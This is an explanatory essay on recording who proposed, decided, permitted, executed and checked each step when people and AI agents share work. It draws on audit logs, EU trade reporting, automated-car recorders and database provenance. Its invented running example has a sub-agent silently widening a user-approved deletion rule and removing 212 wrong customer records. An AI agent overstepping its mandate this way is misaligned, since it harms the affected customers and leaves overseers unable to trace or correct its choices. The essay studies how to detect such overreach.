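# Recording who decided what when people and AI agents work together

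## What an oversight trail is, and the example used throughout

An oversight trail is a record that shows a reviewer who proposed, decided, permitted, carried out and checked each step of a task shared by people and AI agents. Ordinary computer logs list events, but often don't show whether a person chose an event, approved it or never saw it. Several fields have other names for similar records. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026), a paper on AI agents that help run laboratory experiments, uses "decision-level provenance" for a record of who proposed, approved, rejected or corrected an action, together with the evidence behind the decision. Security engineers mostly say "audit trail", an older and narrower term. NIST's *Audit Trails* (1997), a bulletin from the US standards institute, defines it as a series of records of computer events.

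### Agents, tool calls, traces and provenance

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a shell, a browser or a database, over many steps to pursue a goal someone gave it. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) describes its work as a loop. A person or another program sends a request. The agent's software passes the model the request as context, along with standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the results of earlier steps. The model's output specifies a tool. The software runs that tool and passes the result back to the model, and this repeats until the model or the software reaches a stopping condition.

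Each use of a tool is a tool call, a single action such as running a command or changing a record. Nobody writes the sequence of calls in advance, and the person who made the request does not have to see any of them. A tool can also be another AI agent, which runs its own loop. An agent that takes instructions from another agent is called a sub-agent.

A log is a file to which a program adds a line whenever something of interest happens. A trace is a fuller record, in order, of one agent run. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, includes in a trace the instructions, the documents the agent retrieved, the tool calls and their outputs, the messages between agents and the final response.

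Provenance is a record of what produced something: the data, the steps and the parties involved. It goes further than a trace because it includes how the recorded items relate, such as which step produced a given file. Wang and colleagues warn that a tool's output can influence a decision without justifying it, and that a false item in an agent's memory can cause an action without supporting it. A record of what led to an action therefore doesn't show whether the action was justified. An oversight trail must also link each action to the human decision that covered it, if there was one.

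### The worked example

The following case is invented. A company's customer database has filled up with duplicates, and Dana, who works with it, wants them gone.

| Step | Who | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| E1 | Omar, a team lead | Sets a standing permission to run any Python script. |
| E2 | Dana | Asks agent A to remove duplicate customer records. |
| E3 | Agent A | Proposes to match records on email address and delete the older record. |
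| E4 | Dana | Approves that plan. |
| E5 | Agent A | Passes the scripting to sub-agent B. |
| E6 | Sub-agent B | Widens the match to surname plus postcode. |
| E7 | The script | Runs under Dana's credentials and deletes 1,240 records. Of these, 1,028 match by email; 212 match only by the wider rule and belong to different people. |

The 212 could include cases like that of a mother and her adult son who live at the same address and share a surname and postcode. After E7, the company's systems no longer list one of them as a customer.

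A decision is a commitment to take, defer or reject a course of action, and the example has more than one. At E1 Omar creates a standing permission, a rule that lets a class of later actions run without anyone asking again. At E4 Dana gives an approval, a recorded act by which someone with authority lets a proposed action go ahead. This definition leaves open how much an approval proves. The agents' mandate is what Dana asked for and approved, which is to remove duplicates, matching on email and keeping the newer record. The mandate is narrower than the standing permission, which covers "any Python script", including many that Dana never asked for. The delegation chain is the path from Dana through A and B to the script.

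### What the database log would hold

Suppose the company runs PostgreSQL, a widely used open-source database, together with pgAudit, an extension that writes audit entries. Suppose also that B's script works out the matches itself and sends the database only a list of record numbers to delete. In the format that pgAudit's *Open Source PostgreSQL Audit Logging* sets out, the deletion leaves a single line:

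```
2026-11-12 14:32:07.218 GMT dana crm [4127]: LOG:  AUDIT: SESSION,1,1,WRITE,DELETE,TABLE,public.customers,DELETE FROM customers WHERE id = ANY($1),<not logged>,1240
```

From left to right, the log entry contains the time, the database user, the database, the process number, the kind of command, the table, the text of the command, a blank where the record numbers would go, and the number of rows. It means that Dana deleted 1,240 rows.

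This log records more than PostgreSQL does by default. The default settings record no statements and start each log line with only a time and a process number, so Dana's name would be missing too. pgAudit omits row counts and the values passed with a command unless an administrator turns those options on. Here the administrator turned on row counts but not values, so the line does not identify which customer records disappeared.

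It also leaves out:

- Omar's standing permission, which let the script run without a further question to anyone;
- Dana's request, A's plan, and the fact that she approved a match on email address only;
- agents A and B, and the handover between them;
- the change of rule at E6;
- the split between 1,028 real duplicates and 212 other people;
- whether Dana issued the command herself.

Turning on more log settings would fill some of these gaps. If the log included values, it would show all 1,240 record numbers, but it would not distinguish the 212. If B had written the matching rule into the database command instead of into Python, the log would contain the words "surname" and "postcode", but not the plan Dana approved, so a reviewer would have nothing to compare them with. PostgreSQL's most detailed standard format has 26 columns, and none records who proposed or approved an action. The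 closest is the application name, which the connecting program supplies itself.

The agents' traces alone would not settle the matter either. B's trace would probably contain the script and whatever instruction A passed down, but Dana's approval is in her conversation with A, and Omar's permission is in a settings file. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes the same kind of gap. One agent hands a task to another, which uses a third-party add-on to call an outside service. The log shows only the second agent's call, so a reader can see which party executed the action but not the chain that led to it.

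### Why logs for people and fixed programs fail here

The line about Dana contains no mistake and records what early guidance on audit logs asked for. The US National Computer Security Center's *A Guide to Understanding Audit in Trusted Systems* (1987) required the date and time, the type of event, whether it succeeded, the name of any deleted object, and an identifier for the person on whose behalf the program was running, in this case Dana.

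The guide's stated objective was to trace events to the individual or process that took an action "or on whose behalf the actions were taken". For decades, treating these as alternatives did little harm, because a person typed a command or started a program that did a known thing, and one name served for both. If Dana had written a bad script herself in 1997, the log line would have looked the same, but she would have known the rule she had used. In E1 to E7, no person sees the wider rule at any point, so one name no longer serves for both.

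The older way of classifying errors has the same problem. NIST wrote that an audit trail can often separate operator-induced errors, where the system may have performed exactly as instructed, from system-created ones, such as those caused by poorly tested replacement code. The 212 deletions don't fit well in either class. Dana didn't ask for matching on surname, and the script did what its code specified. The surname matching was introduced between Dana's instruction and the script, at a step that is neither an operator's command nor a malfunction in the usual sense.

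This comes from a difference in where the choices are made. If the nightly clean-up job is a fixed program, an investigator who knows it ran can read its code, because somebody wrote down everything it could do beforehand. Oswal and Cadeddu (2026), in *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime*, point out that an agent has no such code to consult, because the model selects the action and composes its parameters at the moment of the call. Agents may also exist for only one task, and anyone who can call the right service can create one, so a register of known agents will tend to be incomplete. If an agent uses a person's credentials, every downstream log shows its actions as if they were that person's own. Oswal and Cadeddu work for a company that builds controls for agents, and they argue from design without offering measurements. The point about credentials hardly needs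 measurements, because the line above already shows it.

Papers on scientific computing have reached a similar view. *AI-Driven Scientific Computing Workflows* (2026) observes that conventional records can show that one task used another's output, and calls for records that also explain why the workflow took that path. *K-Dense BYOK* (2026), which presents a research assistant that keeps its own lab notebook, adds that an agent may decide each step only when it gets there, so a record of its work must track those choices as they happen.

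The steps also have to stay in order and connected. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) treats a sequence of actions, not a single action, as the unit of harm. E5 is an ordinary handover, and Omar had allowed running a Python script. The problem is visible only when E4, E6 and E7 are read together. Engineers already use distributed tracing to follow one request through many servers. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) proposes something analogous for agents, in which investigators would reconstruct a path of decisions instead of requests.

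Kasselman and colleagues set a minimum for what each audit event should record, which includes the agent's identifier, the user it acts for, the resource, the requested action and whether the system allowed it. E7 would then read "agent B, for Dana, customer table, delete, allowed". This is an improvement because the record now identifies B, but it still omits the terms of Dana's approval and B's change to them. The draft defines an agent's "mission" as the task a user gives it, but leaves how a mission is turned into permissions out of scope.

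Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026) address the missing links in *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*. They write that traditional logs hold entries such as "payment executed" with no clear link to what the user intended or approved. They imagine a traveller who asks her agent for a cheap flight. Her agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and she ends up with a non-cancellable business-class ticket and no way to find out which of the three agents went wrong.

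Under their proposal, the user's software, the agents and the outside services each write their own records, and a shared identifier links them. *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026), the draft's earlier version, includes sample records with separate fields for the actor and the party "on behalf of" whom it acts, which removes the ambiguity of 1987. Another field refers to the event that prompted the action.

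None of this is an agreed standard yet. *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (Kühlewind, 2026) proposed a session on the subject at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet, but the request was unsuccessful in July 2026. An IETF working group has adopted the draft by Kasselman and colleagues, which is still in progress under a new name.

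### The three uses of the trail

People want an oversight trail so that they can reconstruct events, detect overreach and establish accountability. These purposes correspond closely to the questions that Nian and colleagues expect after an incident: what happened, whether the system complied with policy, and who or what was responsible.

Reconstruction means rebuilding the sequence of events afterwards. In the worked example, a reviewer with a good trail could write out the table of E1 to E7 without interviewing anyone. Nian and colleagues distinguish coverage, whether an action appears in the record at all, from fidelity, whether the record keeps enough detail to rebuild it. Reconstruction needs both. The database line records the action but leaves out much of that detail. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers record even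 the plans an agent rejected, and how retrieved information influenced its decisions. In the example, those records could help explain why B dropped the email rule.

An agent overreaches when it takes an action that no human decision in force at the time covers. Detecting this requires comparing the action with the decisions, but most logs record only the action. Nian and colleagues make this point precise by checking a rule against a record, with three possible results: comply, violate, or undecidable. If the rule depends on a field that is missing from the record for every step that bears on the rule, the result is always undecidable, however many events the log contains.

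The database log can't show whether the agent followed the rule "delete only records that match in the way the user approved", because it has no field for what the user approved. More lines of the same kind would not help. If E4 and E6 are both on record, software could compare them before E7, while all the customer records still exist. It is harder to determine whether Omar's permission at E1 counts as a decision that covers the wider match. That depends on what he meant by it and how he recorded it.

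Accountability is the ability to determine whether the system complied and to assign responsibility if it did not. Nian and colleagues distinguish it from auditability, which is whether a system leaves enough trustworthy evidence to do this, and from auditing, which is the work of examining that evidence. A trail can supply the evidence, but someone must still make the judgement, which also depends on contracts, job descriptions and law. The trail can keep the contributions of Omar, Dana, agent A and sub-agent B separate for whoever makes it. The database line contains only one name, so a hurried reader may assume that the party named is the one responsible.

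## Telling a decision from an action

"Dana deleted the customers" could mean that Dana chose to delete them, or only that the deletion ran under her name. An oversight trail has to distinguish the two, which requires four terms with fixed meanings.

A decision, as defined earlier, is a commitment, while an action is something a person or program carries out, such as a tool call. Either can happen without the other. If Dana had turned down agent A's plan, she would have made a decision, but the database log would not show it. If a program came with a setting that deletes old files every night and nobody noticed, it would delete files without any decision by its users.

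*Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* uses nearly the same definition, and separates a decision from an "idea", which is a proposed course of action. An instruction that raises an action for the first time counts as both an idea and a decision, so at E2 Dana proposes the clean-up and decides on it in the same message. A relayed message is grouped with the original decision rather than counted as a new one, so if A tells B at E5 that Dana approved the plan, the decision is still Dana's.

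A permission is a rule or access right that allows an action to run without committing anyone to it. Omar's rule about Python scripts would have stayed in force even if nobody had ever run one. A database administrator who grants Dana write access permits her later deletions but does not decide which customers to delete. An approval concerns one particular proposal, but the person who approves an action does not always decide on it.

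### Five fields for each step

A record of each step therefore needs five fields: who proposed it, who decided on it, who permitted it, who executed it and who checked it. Checking means comparing the step with what someone asked for, before or after it happens. Any of the fields can name software. "Sub-agent B" under "decided" means that B's output, rather than a person's choice, settled the matter. It implies nothing about whether B has a mind.

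| Step | Proposed | Decided | Permitted | Executed | Checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E1: standing permission | Omar | Omar | Omar, as team lead | Omar | No one |
| E2: request | Dana | Dana | Not stated | Dana | No one |
| E3: plan | Agent A | No one yet | Dana, by her request | Agent A | Dana at E4, if she read it |
| E4: approval | Agent A | Dana | Dana | Dana | No one |
| E5: handover | Agent A | Agent A | Not stated | Agent A | No one |
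| E6: wider match | Sub-agent B | Sub-agent B | No one | Sub-agent B | No one |
| E7: 1,028 email matches | Agent A | Dana | Omar, at E1 | The script, as Dana | No one |
| E7: 212 other records | Sub-agent B | Sub-agent B | Omar, at E1 | The script, as Dana | No one |

E7 takes two rows because one command carried out two decisions. Those rows have the same entries for who permitted, executed and checked the deletion. They differ only in who proposed it and who decided on it, so a record without those two fields could not separate the 212 wrongly deleted customers from the rest.

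Merging fields has the same effect. A single "authorised by" field would list Omar for all 1,240 deletions, because his rule let the script run. A single "user" field would list Dana, as the database log does. The empty cells are useful too, because they show what a reviewer would want to ask about. Nothing in the case establishes that Dana's job allowed her to order deletions, or that A could hand work to another agent.

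The permission field needs more than a name. By the standard in *SARC* (Besanson, 2026), a proposed design for controlling agents while they run, an auditor should be able to determine, for every recorded action, which constraints applied, where the system evaluated them, what the outcome was and what response followed. At E7, the answers would be that Omar's rule applied, the software evaluated it before the script ran, the script passed, and the run went ahead. These answers are correct but don't reveal the problem. Besanson acknowledges that if a rule misses a class of harmful actions, the system is auditable against the wrong specification. A complete record of permissions therefore still needs a record of decisions next to it.

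Some fields in the record will need several names. In the X-ray experiments, about half of all decisions incorporated another participant's input, according to an audit that relied largely on language models to read the transcripts. A form with room for only one decider would have left out the other contributors to those decisions.

### The claim that every agent action is a human decision

Someone might object that the "decided" field is unnecessary, because a person is behind everything an agent does. Set out in steps, the argument is:

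1. A person started each run.
2. Whoever starts a run decides everything that follows in it.
3. So a person decided each action.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true, and the first premise is close enough to true. A timer or another agent may start a particular run, but somebody set the timer or gave the original task.

E6 is a problem for the second premise. Dana had committed to matching on email address only and had never considered surnames or postcodes. If starting the run meant that she decided on the wider match, she would have decided on both rules at once, although they give different answers for 212 customers.

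Deciding to take a risk is different from deciding on the bad outcome. Even if Dana knew that agents sometimes improvise and went ahead anyway, she decided only to take that risk. Similarly, a man who lends his car to a careless friend has decided to risk a crash without deciding to crash the car.

The premise would be more plausible if Dana had written "match them however you think best". Her decision would then cover the wider match, and B would not have overreached. But B would still have picked the rule, and the record should show both that B chose it and that Dana had left the choice open.

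Another defence is to read "decides" as "is answerable for". Employers often answer for things their employees did without asking, and it may be right for Dana or her company to answer for all 1,240 deletions. But the conclusion then becomes a different claim, that a person is answerable for each action. That claim doesn't identify where the surname rule came from, which the company needs to know to stop the same thing happening next month.

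If we accepted the second premise, overreach would also be impossible by definition, because some human decision would cover every action. The "decided" field would name Dana in every row from E2 onwards, so it would carry no information.

Somebody set the AI agent's task, and the audit trail should link the agent's actions to that person. Otherwise, a company could blame "the AI" for a run its own staff started.

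### The claim that only the last chooser decides

At E7, Dana chose to delete 1,028 of the records, by a rule she had approved, and B only put her choice into code. B was the decider only for the other 212. The opposite view, that a decision belongs to whoever made the last choice before the action, wrongly makes B the decider for all the records because B wrote the script after everyone else had finished.

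The view also gives odd results when the order of events changes. Suppose the software had shown Dana one more box, "Run cleanup.py?", and she had clicked yes. She would then have made the last choice, so the view would count her as having decided on a matching rule she had never seen. A company could assign every decision to its staff by adding such a box at the end.

Different parties can decide different features of the same action, but both views assume that each action has one decider. Dana decided to remove duplicates and keep the newer record. B decided how to match the 212. When a customer calls to ask why she is no longer in the system, the matching rule is the feature that matters, so the decision record should identify who chose it.

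### What trading reports record

Financial regulators have divided actions in this way for years. Since January 2018, investment firms in the EU have had to report each trade to the authorities in a form set by *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/590* (2016). The regulation is meant to help catch market abuse, and it states that the persons or computer algorithms that make investment decisions may be responsible for such abuse.

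Field 57 identifies the person or algorithm within the firm responsible for the investment decision, meaning the choice to buy or sell a particular instrument. Field 59 identifies the person or algorithm responsible for execution. If a trader decides to buy shares for her firm and an algorithm picks the exchange, field 57 contains her national identifier and field 59 contains the algorithm's code. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016), which covers firms that trade by algorithm, also distinguishes software that determines what to buy or sell from software that executes orders.

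The word "execution" is misleading here because field 59 records who made a decision. Under Article 9, it identifies whoever determined the trading venue, the firm to send the order to, or any other condition of the order's execution. The two fields therefore separate deciding what to do from deciding how to do it, and neither matches the "executed" field in the table above. Guidelines from the EU's markets regulator, ESMA (2016), confirm this reading. If a client dictates the details of a trade, including the venue, the firm enters the code NORE in field 59, even though it carried out the trade.

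Under the regulation, software can be the recorded decider. The firm must give each algorithm a designation that is unique to its code or trading strategy, consistent, and unique over time, so an investigator can find out which program made the choice. When one firm passes an order to another under the regulation's transmission rules, it must also tell the second firm who made the investment decision, and the second firm includes that in its own report. At E5, A had no comparable duty to give B the terms of Dana's decision.

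However, each field holds only one responsible party, which the firm chooses. If several people made the investment decision, the firm determines which of them had primary responsibility, using criteria it set in advance. The same applies to execution if a person and an algorithm were both involved. For the investment decision, Article 8 covers several people but not a person and an algorithm together, as with Dana and B. In that case, ESMA's guidelines have the firm enter the algorithm's code if the algorithm was "primarily responsible". Applied to E7, these rules would make a company choose between Dana and B for all 1,240 records. If it went by the number of records, it would pick Dana, and the 212 would be counted as hers.

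Some entries also come from a legal assumption. According to ESMA, a firm that trades with its own money is "deemed" to have made the investment decision, even if a client may have started the trade, because the firm is risking its own books. That is a reasonable way to allocate responsibility, but readers can't rely on field 57 to show who actually made the decision. The two fields also leave out who proposed the trade and whether anyone checked it.

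The distinction has survived recent efforts to shorten the reports. ESMA's *Final Report on the Call for Evidence on a comprehensive approach* (2026) lists eight optional fields that national supervisors should stop prioritising, and fields 57 and 59 are not among them. Linklaters' *ESMA's final report proposes annual net cost savings* (2026) puts a replacement EU system in the second half of 2031 at the earliest. In the UK, *PS26/15* (2026), from the financial regulator, the FCA, cuts the form from 65 fields to 52 from April 2028, as part of changes that the FCA expects to save firms more than £100 million a year.

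Under one of the British changes, trading venues that report on behalf of others will no longer have to identify the individual who made a decision. They will instead enter a new code, NPEX, which means that a natural person decided. If an algorithm decided, they must still identify it, so the reports will continue to distinguish human decisions from software decisions. The FCA explains that venues don't oversee the individuals who make these decisions, so the personal data is prone to errors, and that it can ask the trading firm for a name when it needs one.

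### What automated cars record

The car rules deal with control passing back and forth between the driver and the car. The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane keeping systems, which steer, accelerate and brake on motorway-type roads for long periods without driver input. The regulation came into force in January 2021, and the United Nations (2020) treaty listing shows 57 parties.

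Every car with such a system must carry a data store whose stated purpose is to enable investigators to determine the interactions between the system and the human driver. It must record at least:

- each activation of the system;
- each deactivation, and whether the driver used the off switch, the steering wheel, the accelerator or the brake;
- each "transition demand", in which the system asks the driver to take over, with one of eight reasons, such as a system failure or an unbuckled driver;
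- each time the system reduced or suppressed the driver's input, which it may do if that input would cause an imminent collision;
- emergency manoeuvres, detected collisions and severe failures.

Each entry has a date and a time accurate to within a second, and investigators must be able to identify the software version in use. If two entries have the same time, the record must show which came first. The regulation also requires protection against tampering.

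This record keeps a request separate from the response to it. A transition demand is one entry and the driver's takeover is another, so an investigator can see when the system issued a demand and the driver didn't take over. The regulation also departs from the argument that whoever starts a run decides everything in it. The driver switches the system on, but from then on the system performs the driving task "instead of the driver". This rule covers who performs the task and doesn't settle who is legally to blame for a crash.

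A log of this kind for Dana's clean-up would contain an activation at E2, no request to take over, no override and a finish at E7. It would show that the agents had control when the matching rule changed and that neither returned the choice to Dana. The entry for suppressed driver input suggests a record that agents lack, which the software would have to write whenever it departed from the person's instructions. A car can detect such a conflict because a push on the brake is a physical signal, but software would have to compare a script with an approved plan to detect the one at E6.

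The car record contains little about the system's own choices. For example, the start of a lane change only has to be kept if it came within 30 seconds before an event such as a collision or an emergency manoeuvre, or within five seconds before an override. An investigator can tell that the system was driving, but not why it picked the left lane. The required entries don't identify the driver either. This is tolerable in a car because other evidence usually establishes who was in the driver's seat, but it would not be tolerable in a company where forty people can give tasks to the same agent.

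### Hard cases

Omar may have set his rule in the spring and forgotten it by November. The rule was a real decision, but it was about a class of scripts. EU trading law makes a similar distinction. Under Article 2(5)(i) of the 2017 regulation, a firm doesn't report certain events that follow from terms fixed in advance, where the investor makes no decision at the time. ESMA's example is a company that redeems part of a bond early, as the bond's terms allow. But firms must report bulk orders made under savings plans because, according to ESMA, "some decision is taken" at the time of each purchase, even though the purchases follow a plan. E7 resembles the savings plan. Even with Omar's rule in place, somebody still had to choose what the script would do, so Omar belongs under "permitted", not "decided".

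If A had offered Dana a menu of three matching rules and she had picked one, A would have proposed and Dana would have decided. The 2017 regulation uses "investment decision" even for an offer that the investor can only accept or refuse, so a choice still counts as a decision when someone else wrote the terms. But A's menu might have left out merging the records, or listing them for a person to look at first. The "proposed" field should therefore keep the whole menu, because a record of only the chosen option wouldn't show how narrow the choice was.

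**Silence.** A writes that it will start in ten minutes unless Dana objects, but Dana is in a meeting and doesn't reply. She hasn't committed to anything, so her name doesn't belong under "decided". If she had agreed earlier that A could proceed whenever she didn't answer in time, her name would belong under "permitted", because that agreement is a standing permission. The car rules take a cautious approach to silence. If the driver doesn't respond to a transition demand, the system must carry out a manoeuvre that minimises risk, and the log records the manoeuvre. An agent's trail should likewise record "no answer" as a separate entry, so that a later reader can't mistake it for a yes.

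If A recommends a plan and Dana clicks "approve" two seconds after it appears, Dana has made the decision. ESMA applies the same rule to investment advice, where a client who accepts a recommendation has made the decision herself. But two seconds is barely enough to read a sentence, so the click is weak evidence for listing Dana under "checked". The record should show both when the plan appeared and when she approved it.

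**An unstated default.** The plan Dana approved doesn't define "older". "Delete the older record" could mean the record created first or the one that has gone longest without an update, and B's script had to use one or the other. If B chose, B belongs under "decided". If the script relied on a library's built-in behaviour and the trace contains nothing about the question, the accurate entry is "no one; library default". Guidance on algorithmic trading reproduced by regalert.today counts a trade as algorithmic if an algorithm determines any individual parameter of the order beyond routing it, even if a human intervenes. An algorithm that only informs a trader of an opportunity doesn't make the trade algorithmic. Applied to agents, that test would flag almost everything they do, but it would still be a reasonable way to find the parameters that no person set.

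**A second model as approver.** If the company had a model, C, approve each script before it ran, C's approval would belong under "permitted" and "checked", beside the name of the person who gave C that power. The record would also have to state what C checked. If C was instructed to block dangerous commands, its approval of B's script means only that the script looked safe to run, and C might never have received Dana's plan. If C had the plan, it could have caught the change at E6 and stopped the deletion. Either way, no person decided on the wider match, and adding more models would not change that.

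## How databases trace a result to its inputs

To undo the damage at E7, the company has to know which of the 1,240 deletions followed the email rule that Dana approved and which followed only sub-agent B's wider rule. The database log doesn't distinguish the two groups. Database researchers have worked for 25 years on the similar problem of finding the inputs that produced a given row of a result. They call this lineage, which is one part of provenance.

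### Why, where and how

A query computes a new table from stored ones. *Why and Where* (Buneman, Khanna and Tan, 2001) distinguishes two kinds of provenance, or origin. The why-provenance of a result is the source data that influenced its existence. The where-provenance of a value is the location in the source from which the query extracted it. *Provenance Semirings* (Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen, 2007) added how-provenance, which records how the query combined the inputs.

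A survey by Cheney, Chiticariu and Tan (2009), *Provenance in Databases*, explains all three with a travel website that has a table of agencies and a table of tours. These are the rows that matter here:

| Agencies | Name | Phone | Home city |
|---|---|---|---|
| t1 | BayTours | 415-1200 | San Francisco |
| t2 | HarborCruz | 831-3000 | Santa Cruz |

| Tours | Agency | Destination | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
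| t3 | BayTours | San Francisco | cable car |
| t5 | BayTours | Santa Cruz | boat |
| t6 | BayTours | Monterey | boat |
| t7 | HarborCruz | Monterey | boat |

Suppose a query asks for the name and phone number of every agency that offers a boat tour. The database pairs each agency with its tours, keeps the pairs that involve a boat, and drops every column except name and phone. One row of the result is "BayTours, 415-1200".

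Why-provenance is based on witnesses, which are sets of input rows that are each enough to put a given row in the result. Here {t1, t5} and {t1, t6} are witnesses, so the why-provenance is {{t1, t5}, {t1, t6}}. Adding an irrelevant row to a witness produces another witness, so the definition keeps only a small set of witnesses that the database can work out from the query. An older method gives the flat list {t1, t5, t6}, which doesn't show that either boat tour would have been enough.

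The where-provenance of "415-1200" is the phone cell of t1. The boat tours help explain why the row is in the result, but the number didn't come from them.

The how-provenance is t1·t5 + t1·t6. The dot joins rows that the query used together, and the plus sign separates alternative derivations. Here it adds little to the why-provenance, but it adds more for a query about the cities each agency serves. For BayTours in San Francisco, Cheney and colleagues get t1² + t1·t3, because one of the two derivations uses t1 twice. The why-provenance, {{t1}, {t1, t3}}, doesn't show that repeated use. A reader can derive why-provenance from how-provenance, but can't always do the reverse.

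All three depend on how the query is written. If the boat query takes the agency's name from the tours table instead of the agencies table, the result is the same for any data, but the where-provenance of "HarborCruz" changes from t2 to t7. So when agents write their own queries, two scripts that delete the same customers can leave different provenance. Minimal witnesses, which contain no smaller witness, are the same however the query is written.

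### The token calculation

Green and colleagues give each input row its own symbol, called a token, and have the database calculate with the tokens as it processes the rows. When a query joins two rows, the database multiplies their tokens. When it reaches the same result row by two routes, it adds the two expressions. A filter multiplies the row's expression by 1 if the row passes and by 0 if it fails, and a row that isn't in the table has the value 0.

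The tokens follow the rules of school arithmetic without subtraction or division. Order doesn't matter, multiplication distributes over addition, adding 0 or multiplying by 1 changes nothing, and multiplying by 0 gives 0. Mathematicians call such a structure a commutative semiring. Green and colleagues show that a standard list of laws about queries, for example that the order of the tables in a join makes no difference, holds exactly when the annotations form a commutative semiring.

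Here are five invented records from Dana's customer table, numbered from oldest to newest:

| Record | Name | Email | Postcode |
|---|---|---|---|
| r7 | Maria Silva | maria@mail | 4021 |
| r9 | Maria Silva | maria@mail | 4388 |
| r12 | Paulo Silva | paulo@mail | 4021 |
| r15 | Ruth Okafor | ruth@mail | 5170 |
| r18 | Ben Okafor | ben@mail | 5170 |

Maria moved house and signed up again, so r7 and r9 are real duplicates. Paulo is her former husband, who stayed at the old address. Ruth is Ben's mother.

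The rules need tokens too, so let e stand for the email rule and w for B's wider rule. *Update Exchange with Mappings and Provenance*, a second paper from the same group (Green, Karvounarakis and colleagues), describes a system in which biology databases copy data from one another under fixed, named rules. One row in its example has the provenance m1(p3) + m4(p1p2), meaning that rule m1 produced it from p3, and rule m4 also produced it from p1 and p2 together. A laboratory that distrusts m1 and p2 has to reject the row, because each route contains something it distrusts. A laboratory that distrusts p1 and p2 can keep it, because the first route uses neither. For Dana's clean-up, the simplest way to get the same effect is to store the two rules as rows of a small table and join each match to its rule.

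B's script makes a list of every record that has a newer match. The calculation for r7 has three steps:

1. r7 and r9 have the same email address, which gives e·r7·r9.
2. r7 and r12 have the same surname and postcode, which gives w·r7·r12.
3. Both routes put r7 on the list, so its provenance is e·r7·r9 + w·r7·r12.

Ruth's record, r15, matches only Ben's, and only by the wider rule, so its provenance is w·r15·r18.

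Setting w to 0 and every other token to 1 shows what the approved rule alone would have deleted. For r7 the result is 1·1·1 + 0·1·1 = 1, so the script would still have deleted it. For r15 the result is 0·1·1 = 0, so the script would have kept Ruth's record. Across the whole list, 1,028 expressions are nonzero and 212 are 0, and the records for those 212 are the ones to restore.

A flat list of inputs would not support this calculation. The list for r7 would be {e, w, r7, r9, r12}, and a reviewer who noticed w in it might restore a real duplicate. Why-provenance with rule tokens would be enough, because {{e, r7, r9}, {w, r7, r12}} still contains a complete witness after the reviewer crosses out the one with w. The full expression is useful for other questions too, such as how many ways each record got onto the list. Setting every token to 1 and using ordinary arithmetic gives 2 for r7 and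 1 for r15. Green and colleagues give a similar example with duplicate rows, in which one result row has the provenance 2r² + rs. If the input contains five copies of r and one of s, the expression gives 55, which is the number of copies the query returns when run directly.

### Why setting a token to zero works

The calculation works because *Provenance Semirings* proves that running a query on tokens and then substituting values gives the same answer as substituting the values first and then running the query. Setting w to 0 in the finished expressions therefore gives the same result as rerunning B's script without the wider rule on the table as it was before E7. The script doesn't have to be rerun, which helps because the table no longer exists in that state.

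The theorem covers only positive queries, which can match, filter and combine rows but can't test for the absence of one. It doesn't cover "List every customer who has placed no order since 2020", because adding an order can remove a customer from the list, and an arithmetic without subtraction can't express that removal.

The script must also finish its list before it deletes anything. Suppose it deleted records as it went, and an old record's only match was a newer record with the same email address. If the wider rule removed the newer record first, because of some third record, the old one would have no match left and would survive. Without the wider rule, the newer record would stay and the script would delete the old one. Sums and products of tokens can't represent a case like this, where taking a rule away causes an extra deletion.

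Bourhis, Deutch and Moskovitch (2020), in *Equivalence-Invariant Algebraic Provenance for Hyperplane Update Queries*, extend the method to sequences of insertions, deletions and changes by attaching tokens to the commands themselves. If a command with the token p deletes r15, the record's annotation becomes r15 − p, where the minus sign is a special symbol for deletion. Setting p to 0 treats the command as if it never ran, and the expression goes back to r15. An analyst can use this to work out what the database would contain if a set of commands had been aborted.

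This version allows only simple conditions that compare a column with a fixed value, such as "delete record number 15", so it can't match two customers by email address. It also gives one token to each transaction, a group of commands that the database treats as a unit. If E7 ran as one transaction, setting its token to 0 would bring back all 1,240 records, including the duplicates. The company could separate the email deletions from the wider deletions by running them as two transactions, but only if it knew about the wider rule beforehand.

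Cheney and colleagues distinguish a lazy approach, which works out provenance when someone asks for it, from an eager one, which carries annotations along as the query runs. The lazy approach adds no work while the query runs, but it needs the original data. After E7 the deleted customers are no longer in the table, so it would work only if the company had a backup. The eager approach takes extra time and storage on every run, including those nobody ever investigates. ProvSQL, a PostgreSQL add-on that does this kind of tracking, leaves where-provenance off by default because it adds overhead to every query, according to *Where-Provenance* in its manual.

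This kind of add-on wouldn't have helped Dana much anyway. B's script did its matching in Python and sent the database only a list of record numbers, so the database never processed the rules. The script would have had to attach e and w to each match.

### Where the tokens get their meaning

The calculation works equally well whatever e and w stand for. To learn anything about human decisions from it, a reviewer needs a separate record of where each rule came from:

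| Token | Rule | Source |
|---|---|---|
| e | Same email address | Agent A proposed it at E3; Dana approved it at E4 |
| w | Same surname and postcode | Sub-agent B introduced it at E6 |

A person or program has to write these lines when the events happen. If B had labelled both rules e, perhaps because it treated them as one rule for finding duplicates, Ruth's record would have the provenance e·r15·r18. Setting w to 0 would then change nothing, and her deletion would look as if Dana had approved it.

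B could also get the email rule wrong. If its code compared only the part of each address before the @ sign, the "info" addresses of two unrelated firms would match. The resulting deletions would carry the token e, although Dana never approved such matches. A token only identifies a piece of code, so somebody still has to compare that code with the plan. It would be safer if the company's own software assigned the tokens, rather than the agent whose work they are supposed to sort.

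The system for sharing biology data also depends on outside information. Its participants mark each piece of source data as trusted or distrusted and attach conditions to each rule. The software then works out which copied rows they should accept. In Green and colleagues' design, the algebra only calculates the consequences of trust judgments that people supply.

### Databases that people build by hand

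In the cases so far, a query or script produced the result. But curators, who are mostly scientists, build many scientific databases by hand. They read papers, copy entries from other databases and correct mistakes. There is no query to analyse, so the provenance has to come from a record of what the curators did.

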